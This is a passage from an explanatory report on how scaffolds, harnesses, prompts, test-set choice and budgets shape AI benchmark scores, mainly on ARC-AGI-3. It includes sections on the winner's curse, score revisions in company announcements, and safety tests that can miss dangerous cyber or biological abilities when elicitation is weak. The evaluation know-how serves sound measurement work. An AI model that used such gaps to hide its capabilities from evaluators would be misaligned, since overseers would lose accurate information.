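The rows differ in much more than the prompt. Arcgentica's score dates from before April 2026, when ARC Prize made the human baseline easier to match. Its model was also older than the public games, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was known and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Berman's agent had little instruction but a complete record of the game, and such a record alone added 18 points in the PRO-LONG experiments.

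新智元 presents Berman's result as a jump from 30.2% to 96.2% with the same model. The 30.2% score, listed in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), comes from the semi-private games and a harness without those tools, so the 66-point difference doesn't measure the effect of a coding environment.

A strong model's score can still depend heavily on its scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in Berman's set-up and 92.34% as Rodionov's text-only agent, with both running in Codex at xhigh effort on the same public games. Neither set-up required a simulator, but Rodionov's controller made Sol maintain a written description of the game, explain each lost attempt before trying again, and look for overlooked evidence when it had spent many actions on a level. Any of these could have raised the score, as could differences in the action limits or the version of Codex. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* lists a score of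 96.15% for Sol in a third set-up, without experience from earlier runs.

Weaker models may not benefit most from detailed help. Rodionov tried four combinations of model and effort level. Prompts to simplify the simulator lowered the score of the weakest, GPT-5.4 at high effort, and raised the scores of the other three. Tufa Labs entered the 2026 competition with a light coding agent on Qwen 3.6, an open model with only 27 billion weights. According to ARC Prize, the team found that the agent did worse with hand-made tools. Land had a similar experience with detailed prompts on grid puzzles.

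Measuring how much a strong model needs the strategy would require running Opus 5 in Berman's environment with and without Rodionov's instructions, keeping the log, limits and number of runs the same. The games would also have to be hard enough for a difference to show, and the public ones no longer are.

The best evidence from hidden games is GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which doesn't prescribe a way to play. Even so, ARC Prize found that Astra built compact symbolic models of the games, and that once it understood how a game worked, it generally needed about as many actions as a person.

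## Whether the gains carry over to other models, tasks and test sets

Developers tuned most of the prompts and scaffolds in the earlier sections with one model, on one set of puzzles or games. The gains can shrink with a different model or different tasks. A prompt may correct a weakness that another model doesn't have, and a scaffold may depend on a check that another kind of task lacks. Even on new tasks of the same kind, part of the gain may disappear because the original score was partly luck.

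### How choosing the best prompt exaggerates its score

Suppose an optimiser tries 50 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, which puts it at about 60 + 2.25 × 4.9 = 71%. The apparent gain of 11 points comes entirely from picking the highest of 50 noisy scores, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

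Researchers usually test every prompt on the same 100 tasks, so the errors in the scores are partly shared. An easy set of tasks raises all the scores and doesn't help one prompt beat another. If half of the variance is shared, the best prompt's apparent lead falls from 11 points to about 8.

When prompts really do differ, part of the lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected share as

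real share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies, and e is the standard error of each prompt's measured accuracy, excluding any error that all the prompts share. If both are 4.9 points with 100 tasks, the best of 50 prompts will appear to score about 76% but have a true accuracy of about 68%. With 400 tasks, e falls by half and 80% of the best prompt's apparent lead over the average prompt is real.

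Hu and Tang measured the effect by running GEPA with 16 validation questions and then testing the chosen prompts on 600 questions that had played no part in the search. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, and each result is an average of five runs:

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
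| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. This bias affects anyone who runs an optimiser and takes its validation score as the expected accuracy. GEPA's published results are free of it because they come from separate test sets.

The remedy is to test once, on questions that played no part in writing the prompts, choosing among them or deciding when to stop. A developer who sees the test score, changes the prompt and tests again is using the test set for selection. Hu and Tang also tried a small-scale version of this, scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions. This removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

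A larger validation set makes the reported gain more accurate but doesn't always lead to a better prompt. GEPA's real gain was about the same with 16, 64 or 256 validation questions, because the smaller sets left more of the budget for trying new prompts.

### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt tuned for one model often helps another, but it can also hurt it. Lesort and colleagues took the best chess prompt for each of seven models and gave it unchanged to the other models. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered the accuracy of five of the seven others.

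Jev 1.13, one of the weakest players, picks a move from the list of legal ones instead of writing text. The prompt tuned for it helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%, while the best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself reached 16.28%. A large gain on the original model is therefore a poor guide to how well a prompt will transfer.

Studies of other tasks also disagree about how well tuned prompts transfer between models. GEPA prompts tuned on Qwen3-8B gave GPT-4.1 mini about three quarters of the gain it got from prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually still beat the original prompts on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, but generally by less, and a few did worse than the originals. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged tuned prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from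 another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, and about 90% of individual answers stayed the same.

The worst failure to carry over was in grammar correction. According to *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 50.74 with its original prompt and 52.28 with a prompt tuned for it. With the prompt tuned for Google's Gemini, it scored only 23.64 because it missed far more errors.

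Some models also seem to produce more portable prompts than others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened worked examples as far as each of six models could still work with, then tried them on the other models. The shortened examples from Gemma 2 9B worked on all five other models, while those from Qwen 2.5 32B worked on none. This may be because a very short example leaves out details that the original model can fill in but others can't.

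With results this varied, an average share of the gain kept would mean little. The practical conclusion is that a developer who changes models has to test the old prompt again. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a routine for this:

1. Run a set of tests on the new model to find the tasks that now fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts for those tasks, using a guide to the differences between the models.
3. Repeat until every test passes.
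4. Run a broader set of tests to check that the application's existing work still runs properly.

Tursio, the company that developed this routine, says it cut the time needed to change models from a couple of months to a couple of weeks.

An optimiser can also rewrite the prompt for the new model. The method in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) starts from the old prompt, then uses the new model's failures to identify what to change and its successes to identify which instructions to keep. An optimiser that used only the failures could easily delete an instruction that most answers depended on.

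Adapting the prompt may not be worth the effort, though. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic changes produced a prompt clearly better than the old one. With the prompts from MIPROv2, the system made fewer errors on the basic test set, but only because it declined to answer more often, and its accuracy fell on HotpotQA.

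### Moving a scaffold to another model

Scaffolds have transferred fairly well between models. Moghe and Chin's pipeline, Meta-Harness's lookup scaffold and Poetiq's solver all helped more than one model, though by different amounts. This may be because much of what a scaffold does, such as running a program or saving a log, works the same way whatever the model.

The best choice of scaffold can still depend on the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases about conduct rules for banks. The scaffold clearly mattered for two of the models and made no detectable difference for a third. Qwen3.8 Flash Next got 93.6% of cases right when a reviewer checked its work, the best result of the four models in that scaffold. When it had to find the bank's policy by searching, it got 82.1%, the worst of the four. The evidence that scaffolds affect the models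 differently is only suggestive (p = 0.07), but someone who compared the models in just one scaffold could have picked a different winner depending on which scaffold they used.

### One harness on different games

Early in its work on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses for the games. The researchers could see only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. When ARC Prize ran their harnesses on the whole public set, the results were close to all or nothing. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

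*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. These two examples show only that a harness can make a huge difference on one game and none on another. Neither game was among the three that the builders could see, so the 97.1% is a success on an unseen game. The failure on bp35 may also have more to do with the game than with the harness, since few human testers solved it and Symbolica (2026) reports that Arcgentica scored only 0.22% there with the same model.

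All the public games share the same grid, controls and scoring, so moving from one to another is a fairly small change of task. A few experiments have tested larger changes. For example, PRO-LONG's log also helped in NetHack.

Lesort and colleagues tested whether prompts tuned on chess puzzles made models better at playing chess. A model played up to ten moves from each of ten starting positions against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The researchers measured how much worse each move was than the one Stockfish would have chosen.

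Tuning raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's puzzle accuracy by more than 7 points, but its average loss per move in ordinary games fell only from 0.56 to 0.53 pawns, which could be due to chance. Its illegal or unreadable moves rose from 5 in 278 to 10 in 267. Two other models improved just as little on average. Advice such as checking forcing moves first probably helps less in ordinary games, because much of a game consists of sound moves in balanced positions, whereas a puzzle has a tactic to find.

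The same scaffold component can also help on one task and hurt on another. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added context compression to an agent that wrote whole programs from scratch. This cut prompt tokens by 54% with Qwen3.7-Max and 77% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered their scores by 4.86 and 3.85 points, probably because the shortened history left out requirements that the agent needed later. Compaction, which also shortens the history, was one of the two changes that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, but there it replaced a harness that deleted old messages, so even a lossy summary was an improvement.

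### Public and hidden scores of the same systems

A hidden test set shows how a finished system does on unseen tasks of the same kind. These systems have scores on both public and semi-private sets:

| System | Test | Public | Semi-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 competition, no language model | ARC-AGI-1 | 39% | 17% |
| Greenblatt's system with GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 42% | 43% |
| Poetiq's solver with Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 61% | 54% |
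| Land's solver with three models | ARC-AGI-2 | 76.1% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the official harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 13.3% | 7.8% |

A lower score on hidden tasks can mean that the developers tuned the system to the public tasks or that the model had seen those tasks in training. But the hidden tasks may also be harder, the set-up may have changed, or the difference may be chance. Poetiq's public run may have included a second model, and Land's solver couldn't run its code during the semi-private test. Chance could also explain Land's drop of 3 points, because a score near 75% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 4 points.

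Running the plain model on both sets helps to separate these causes. Greenblatt's scaffold scored 33 points higher than a single attempt by GPT-4o alone on the public set and 38 points higher on the hidden set, which gives no sign that the scaffold was fitted to the public puzzles.

Lehmann and Vahdati made a similar comparison for scaffolds that models had revised themselves. They define the "harness adaptation gap" as the gain on games used for feedback minus the gain on games not used in the revisions. Before any revision, the scaffolds scored about the same on both groups, so the groups were similarly difficult. After two revisions, the gap was 5.62 points, with a 95% interval from 1.78 to 9.77. Among the 20 unused games, scores rose on 13 and fell on seven, with changes ranging from a 20-point gain to a 15-point loss.

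In a contest for open-source ARC-AGI-3 agents that closed in June 2026, the third-placed entrant also found that tests on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score, which was based on hidden games. According to ARC Prize, this entrant's framework could propose several actions and have an arbiter choose between them, but the best run had all of these features switched off.

Researchers outside ARC Prize can't use its hidden games, so *Continual-ARC* (2026) created substitutes. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 private candidate games designed to differ from the public ones. A system that does clearly worse on the private games than on the public ones has probably been tuned to the public set. Opus 5.5 at max effort solved all 112 levels it played in the private games and all 100 in the public games. This is weak evidence that Opus 5.5 can handle any unfamiliar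 game, because the same model wrote the private games. The paper also acknowledges that the selection of games depended on the same measurements that show the match between the private and public games.

### What models already know about the tests

Keeping puzzles hidden stops a model from memorising them, but it can still be trained on similar ones. ARC Prize's main evidence of such training, described in the first section, is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colours for the digits 3 and 6 without being told what they were. Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would have had a 1 in 90 chance of matching both.

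Chollet and colleagues can't tell how much this familiarity raises scores. One test could be to swap the digits at random throughout each puzzle, or replace them with letters. The rule would stay the same in most puzzles, so a fall in accuracy would show how much the model relies on the familiar code. This test would not detect practice on common types of rule, such as falling cells or mirrored shapes.

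*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. In task-specific overfitting, developers build or train a system knowing which games they will test it on. To demonstrate the extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. In domain-specific overfitting, developers prepare a system for this type of game in general, by training it on thousands of imitations or writing suitable strategies into the harness. Testing on hidden games can detect task-specific overfitting, but it is less effective against domain-specific overfitting because the same preparation also helps on hidden games.

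Results on public games are particularly weak evidence when a model was trained after the games' release, because its training data may include recordings, explanations of the rules or other people's solutions. The games are deterministic, so a remembered sequence of moves works every time.

Comparing two scaffolds on the same model removes only part of this problem. One scaffold may make it easier for the model to recognise a game and recall its rules, which would exaggerate the scaffold's benefit. If the model already knows a game well enough to win without help, the comparison will understate the benefit.

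The Kepler harness, which has the model write and test a simulator, scored 100% on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that these were final replays after the developer had worked on the same games. The score therefore doesn't show how much Kepler would add on unseen games. An earlier perfect run was invalid because the agent had access to leaked source code.

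### Do better models absorb scaffolds?

ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from scaffolds to be built into commercial models, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a prompting method and became part of OpenAI's o1. If so, the benefit of a scaffold should shrink as models improve. Results on ARC-AGI-2 fit this prediction. In February 2026, Land's solver led the best single model by almost 19 points, but by November GPT-6.2 had passed the solver by 23 points on the same hidden set without such a scaffold.

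The best-controlled evidence comes from machine-learning engineering. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave agents 24 hours per task on 30 tasks from MLE-bench, which compares agents' results with human entries in past competitions. Their own agent, Malena, is a single long coding session with a few basic tools. With the same model, hardware and time, Malena did at least as well as four published scaffolds on every leading model they tested. One scaffold scored higher than Malena on the smaller Gemma 4 31B, but that difference could be due to chance.

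Brilliantov and colleagues also tested individual parts of a scaffold. Letting the model run its own code had by far the largest effect. Changing the rule for choosing which earlier solution to improve made no significant difference. Running three agents that could message each other lowered the share of runs that earned a medal from 55.7% to 33.3%. The strong models therefore did not need an imposed search plan, but they still needed tools to act and to test their work.

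Weaker models can still gain a lot from a scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models, including much stronger ones, wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 48.8% to 76.3%, and all 57 runs scored higher than the model did without a scaffold.

In bug fixing, the benefit of elaborate scaffolding has shrunk with newer models. Hu and colleagues compared published results for OpenHands, an elaborate scaffold, with those for the minimal mini-SWE-agent. OpenHands scored 13.60 percentage points higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.47 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain shrank only partly because the newer model had fewer failures left to fix, since it also fell as a share of the minimal scaffold's failures, from 29% to 16%.

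Others reply that each harder type of task makes scaffolds useful again. Hu and colleagues also have data for this side. They tested OpenCode, another elaborate scaffold, against mini-SWE-agent on two kinds of programming task. The table shows how many points OpenCode added:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro (fixing bugs) | ProgramBench (writing whole programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.67 | 8.80 |
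| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 | 7.34 |

On ProgramBench, an agent has to reproduce an existing program by running it and observing what it does. Only the newest models gained consistently from the more elaborate scaffold, though they supposedly needed it least. On one task, the minimal agent ran the original program three times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. An agent with a fuller scaffold ran it 45 times and passed 75%. All the models had their thinking mode off, and with it on they might have planned this exploration themselves.

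ARC-AGI-3 provides evidence for both sides. ARC Prize found that, at low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.5 points higher with the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so even a very strong model benefited greatly from better handling of its context. But OpenAI already supplies those context features with the model, so this scaffolding has become part of the commercial service, as ARC Prize predicted.

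The benefit also depends on when a scaffold can change. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear gains on ARC-AGI-3 when an agent could revise its scaffold during a game. Lehmann and Vahdati note that the average gain on new tasks was small on Terminal-Bench, where the search for a scaffold took place before the test. A model can't learn the rules of a new game during training, so it needs some way to store what it discovers while playing.

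There may also be a theoretical limit to how much of a scaffold's work a model can learn to do itself. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) constructs a case in which, under standard assumptions about computation, a model provably can't learn to imitate the combined work of a scaffold and another model of the same size. The proof doesn't establish that this happens with the scaffolds people use. A provider could also get around the limit with a larger model or by running the scaffold on its own servers.

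Whether scaffolds appear to help weaker or stronger models more can depend on how researchers measure the gain. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five scaffolds on models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights and could reproduce conflicting trends from the same results by changing the measure. For example, if a scaffold raises a weak model's score from 20% to 50% and a strong one's from 80% to 95%, the weak model gains twice as many points, but the scaffold removes 75% of the strong model's failures and only 37.5% of the weak one's.

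## Whether a score belongs to the model, the scaffold or the budget

OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, from 13.3% to 38.3%, by changing two settings in the software around it. People disagree about which number describes Sol. Some want benchmarks to test every model through one plain interface, because a scaffold can contain its author's knowledge of the task. Others object that a score obtained through a poor interface mostly reflects the interface, and that people use models with tools and memory anyway. Scaffolds also usually make more calls than a plain model does, so a plain model given the same budget might achieve some of their gain.

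### The case for a plain interface

*ARC-AGI-3* compares a model taking its official test to a person who walks into the ARC Prize Foundation's testing centre with no practice, briefing or outside tools. If someone who knows the games writes strategies into a harness, the score also measures that person's intelligence. At launch, the Foundation held that a truly general AI would not need such help with a new task. It therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, although a company could still run its own tools behind its API (the service through which other software calls a model), where the Foundation can't see them.

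The paper accepts that better harnesses are economically valuable and gives them a separate community leaderboard. It warns against treating that leaderboard's scores as evidence of progress towards general intelligence, since developers report their own results and ARC Prize doesn't normally check them.

### The case for the settings people use

OpenAI replied in July 2026 that its models keep their private reasoning from one step to the next, in training and in products such as ChatGPT and Codex. The official harness deleted that reasoning, so it tested Sol under conditions OpenAI's customers would rarely encounter. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings developers use. It has an obvious interest in this advice, but the 25-point gain with the same model and games is good evidence for it.

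Researchers can also mistake the effects of a harness for flaws in the model. In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. It attributed the failures to how the models reason. GPT-5.5, for example, kept switching between theories of what kind of game it was playing and seldom settled on one. But a model might well behave this way if its harness discards its reasoning after every action. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% on the public games when run as an ordinary coding agent that could save notes, even without their searchable log.

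But poor memory doesn't explain every failure. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level with a wrong idea of what a click does. It remembered the idea, applied it to the second level and got stuck.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize told OpenAI that standard settings without any provider's special features keep comparisons fair. The remaining dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of API that lacked features Claude's API already had. If so, that setup may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

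### What a plain interface leaves out

Even a minimal harness needs a rule for conversations that get too long. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested one such rule, deleting the oldest turns. In each short artificial episode, a model saw a fact and later had to pick it out of ten options. With the full conversation, OpenAI's small gpt-6-luna was right in all 200 episodes. With the old turns deleted, it was still right in all 200 if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 if it couldn't, which is close to guessing. The rule's effect on a score can therefore depend on whether the task lets the model recover what was deleted.

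Lencevicius then broke down the 63-point gap between Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores on four games under ARC Prize's two harnesses. The Standard harness deletes old turns, but its prompt includes a sentence inviting the model to repeat anything that should be carried forward. The Provider Adapter doesn't include that sentence, but it summarises old turns and sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

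| What happens to old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted (Standard) | Yes | No | 0% |
| Summarised | No | No | 43% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 86% |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 100% |

With summaries, that one sentence in the prompt accounted for about 27 points. Any capable model can write notes and summaries, so a common interface could have closed most of this gap without provider-specific features. The exact shares are uncertain because each configuration had only one run per game.

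Ai2's *AstaBench*, a set of scientific research tasks, takes a similar middle course. It gives agents a standard set of good search tools, so that a comparison can separate how well they reason about the literature from how much of it they can reach.

### ARC Prize's two conditions and its rules

Since September 2026, ARC Prize has reported ARC-AGI-3 scores from both harnesses. According to its testing policy, one measures how a model does with an interface common to all companies, and the other measures how it does with the features its maker designed for long tasks. The choice of harness can determine which company leads, as it did in December.

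The policy also sets these rules:

- ARC Prize tests commercial models only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month. It reasons that such companies are under commercial pressure to make their models work on many tasks, and so have less reason to tune them to one benchmark.
- Web search stays off, because a search query could leak a hidden task.
- Reported costs use public retail prices.
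- Donors, which include AI companies, can't delay or edit results.
- Outside developers who want a verified score must publish their full solution as a notebook that ARC Prize can run with one click in under 12 hours, spending at most $10,000.

The policy also limits ARC Prize's own semi-private runs to $10,000 each, but ARC Prize lists costs of $17,332 to $48,090 for GPT-6 Astra's runs at medium effort and above. If ARC Prize still holds outside developers to the limit, a scaffold has a smaller budget than the plain model it would be compared with.

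ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the harness, so readers can't tell from the list whether Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 97.72%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 5.81%, used the same harness.

### How OpenAI publicised the 99.9%

The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% without mentioning the harness. TNW criticised OpenAI for declaring an era of artificial general intelligence based on that score, when the same model had scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

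ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day. Its president, Greg Kamradt, praised the model in OpenAI's announcement, but the Foundation said it was not claiming Astra was a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they lack the complexity of the real world.

The published figures also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. A draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the live page gave 99.99%. These figures nearly match ARC Prize's adapter scores at max and high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better setting. According to a note on the page, scores were the maximum at any effort level, and footnotes added further caveats.

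A more important revision raised Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later explained that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Some of the other changes favoured Anthropic's models. OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most tests vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that companies can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a better number. They also complained that Astra's technical documentation didn't say how many questions one of the tests had. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, considered late revisions normal but wanted companies to state what changed each time.

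### Comparing at equal cost

The fair baseline for a scaffold is the plain model with the same budget. The money saved by not running the scaffold can pay for more samples, longer reasoning or a more expensive model.

Suppose a model always solves 30% of the tasks in a test, has a 10% chance per try on another 40%, and never solves the rest. One call costs 5 cents and scores 34% on average. A scaffold that makes 20 calls costs a dollar and scores 60%, an apparent gain of 26 points. But a dollar also buys 20 independent calls to the plain model. If software can check the answers, as it partly can with ARC's demonstration pairs, those calls solve 88% of the second group (1 − 0.9²⁰) and 65% of all tasks, 5 points more than the scaffold.

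If nothing can check the answers, the only option is voting, which picks the most common answer. When a wrong answer is more common than the right one throughout the middle group, voting solves only the original 30%, and the scaffold's lead grows to 30 points. The baseline therefore has to include the best available way of choosing an answer.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared simple baselines with published agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that come with example tests. The baselines called GPT-4 up to five times, in one version raising the temperature with each try, and stopped when a program passed the examples. This method was about as accurate as the best agents they tested, one of which cost more than 50 times as much. They recommend plotting accuracy against cost, so that readers can see whether a complicated agent beats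 a simple one at the same price.

Some scaffolds still show a gain in such a comparison. In Greenblatt's ARC-AGI-1 system, revision raised the score far more than the same number of new samples would have. Moghe and Chin's pipeline has not been tested this way.

Land's ARC-AGI-2 solver is an intermediate case. GPT-5.2 Pro cost about eight times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 and scored only 1.3 points higher, so spending more on a single model probably wouldn't have matched the solver's 20-point lead. But the solver's budget for one puzzle would have bought about 20 answers from GPT-5.2, and nobody has reported how well a vote among them would score.

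A larger budget can't explain the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, because Astra scored higher and cost less with the Provider Adapter at every effort level from medium to max.

Whether two setups have the same budget also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or dollars. In Lencevicius's artificial episodes, gpt-6-luna used 10% to 16% fewer tokens when the harness deleted old turns than when it kept everything, but the bill was 2.9 to 4.0 times as high. Deletion, like compaction, leaves less of the next prompt eligible for the discount on cached input.

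### Compute-equivalent gain

Another way to express the value of a scaffold is to ask how much more training would have had the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed this measure, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If P(C) is the score of a plain model trained with an amount of computation C, and an improvement raises that model's score to P′, the gain is the factor k for which

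P(k × C) = P′

For example, suppose plain models trained with 1, 5 and 25 units of compute score 30%, 40% and 50%, and a scaffold raises the smallest model's score to 45%, halfway between the scores of the other two. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a plain model would need √(5 × 25), or about 11 units, to reach 45%, so k is about 11.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from published methods of prompting, tool use, scaffolding, choosing among answers and further training. Most methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The estimates mattered for policy because a rule based only on training compute would miss improvements that developers make after training.

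The measure needs a family of similar models with known training compute. It has become harder to apply because the leading companies rarely disclose that compute and reasoning training now differs greatly between models. It also ignores running costs, so a method that samples 10,000 answers per question can have a large gain and still be too expensive to use. The value of k also depends on the test. In a harness that keeps deleting what the model has learned, even a much larger model might not match the effect of better memory, in which case no useful value of k would exist.

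### When a safety test finds no dangerous ability

Governments and AI companies test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a model may fail only because the testers used it badly, which could lead a company to release it with too few safeguards. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability.

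Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores show how easily a test can miss an ability. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after two changes that any paying developer could make. If the test had measured a dangerous ability and the safety limit had been 30%, the first score would have been below the limit and the second above it. The objection that a scaffold contains its author's knowledge also matters less for dangerous abilities, because attackers can put their own knowledge into a scaffold.

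A small token budget can also hide a model's ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), using simulated attacks on computer networks, one of them 32 steps long. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker could do the same by paying for more tokens, without needing more skill.

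METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, advises evaluators in its *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) to improve their scaffold on separate development tasks and then read the failed runs. Some failures, such as a refusal or a misunderstood answer format, are easy to fix and reveal little about the model's ability. In early 2026, however, METR reported that two more elaborate scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, did not significantly outperform its own simpler ones on its tasks.

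The large companies have written elicitation into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests with the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) aims to give models suitable scaffolding during tests.

Scaffolds may also improve after a model's release, so a policy needs some margin. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 required a new full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation, even if the model had not changed much.

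The right margin is hard to estimate, especially when a model scores close to zero. On the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, Symbolica's scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on the public games from 0.25% to 36.08%. A margin of 10 or 20 points would not have covered this gain. Evaluators can estimate the margin better by checking whether the score is still rising as they add budget, and by giving skilled engineers time to build a scaffold for the specific task.

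### What a score report should state

An unusual scoring rule does less harm when the developers disclose it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, label their Schema results as self-reported and state their rule for rerunning weak games, so readers can see that these are not single-run scores. A full report of any score would state:

- **Model:** the exact version, the reasoning effort, whether customers can use that setting, and whether the weights changed.
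- **Test set:** public, semi-private or private, the number of tasks, and which of them the scaffold's developers had seen.
- **Scaffold:** the code and prompts, the tools, and what happens to old messages and private reasoning.
- **Attempts:** how many answers the system submitted, how it chose them, how many full runs took place, and which results the developers repeated or discarded.
- **Limits:** the maximum number of tokens, actions and hours, and how many tasks hit a limit.
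- **Cost:** dollars per task at list prices on a given date, with new input, cached input and output counted separately, and the cost of developing or searching for the scaffold.
- **Baseline:** the plain model's score on the same tasks, both with one call and with the scaffold's budget.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval for the score, and whether it covers differences between repeated runs.
- **Verification:** who ran the test, who checked it, and what changed in any later revision.
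- **Elicitation, for safety tests:** who tried to improve the result and for how long, whether the model refused any tasks, and whether its score was still rising when the budget ran out.
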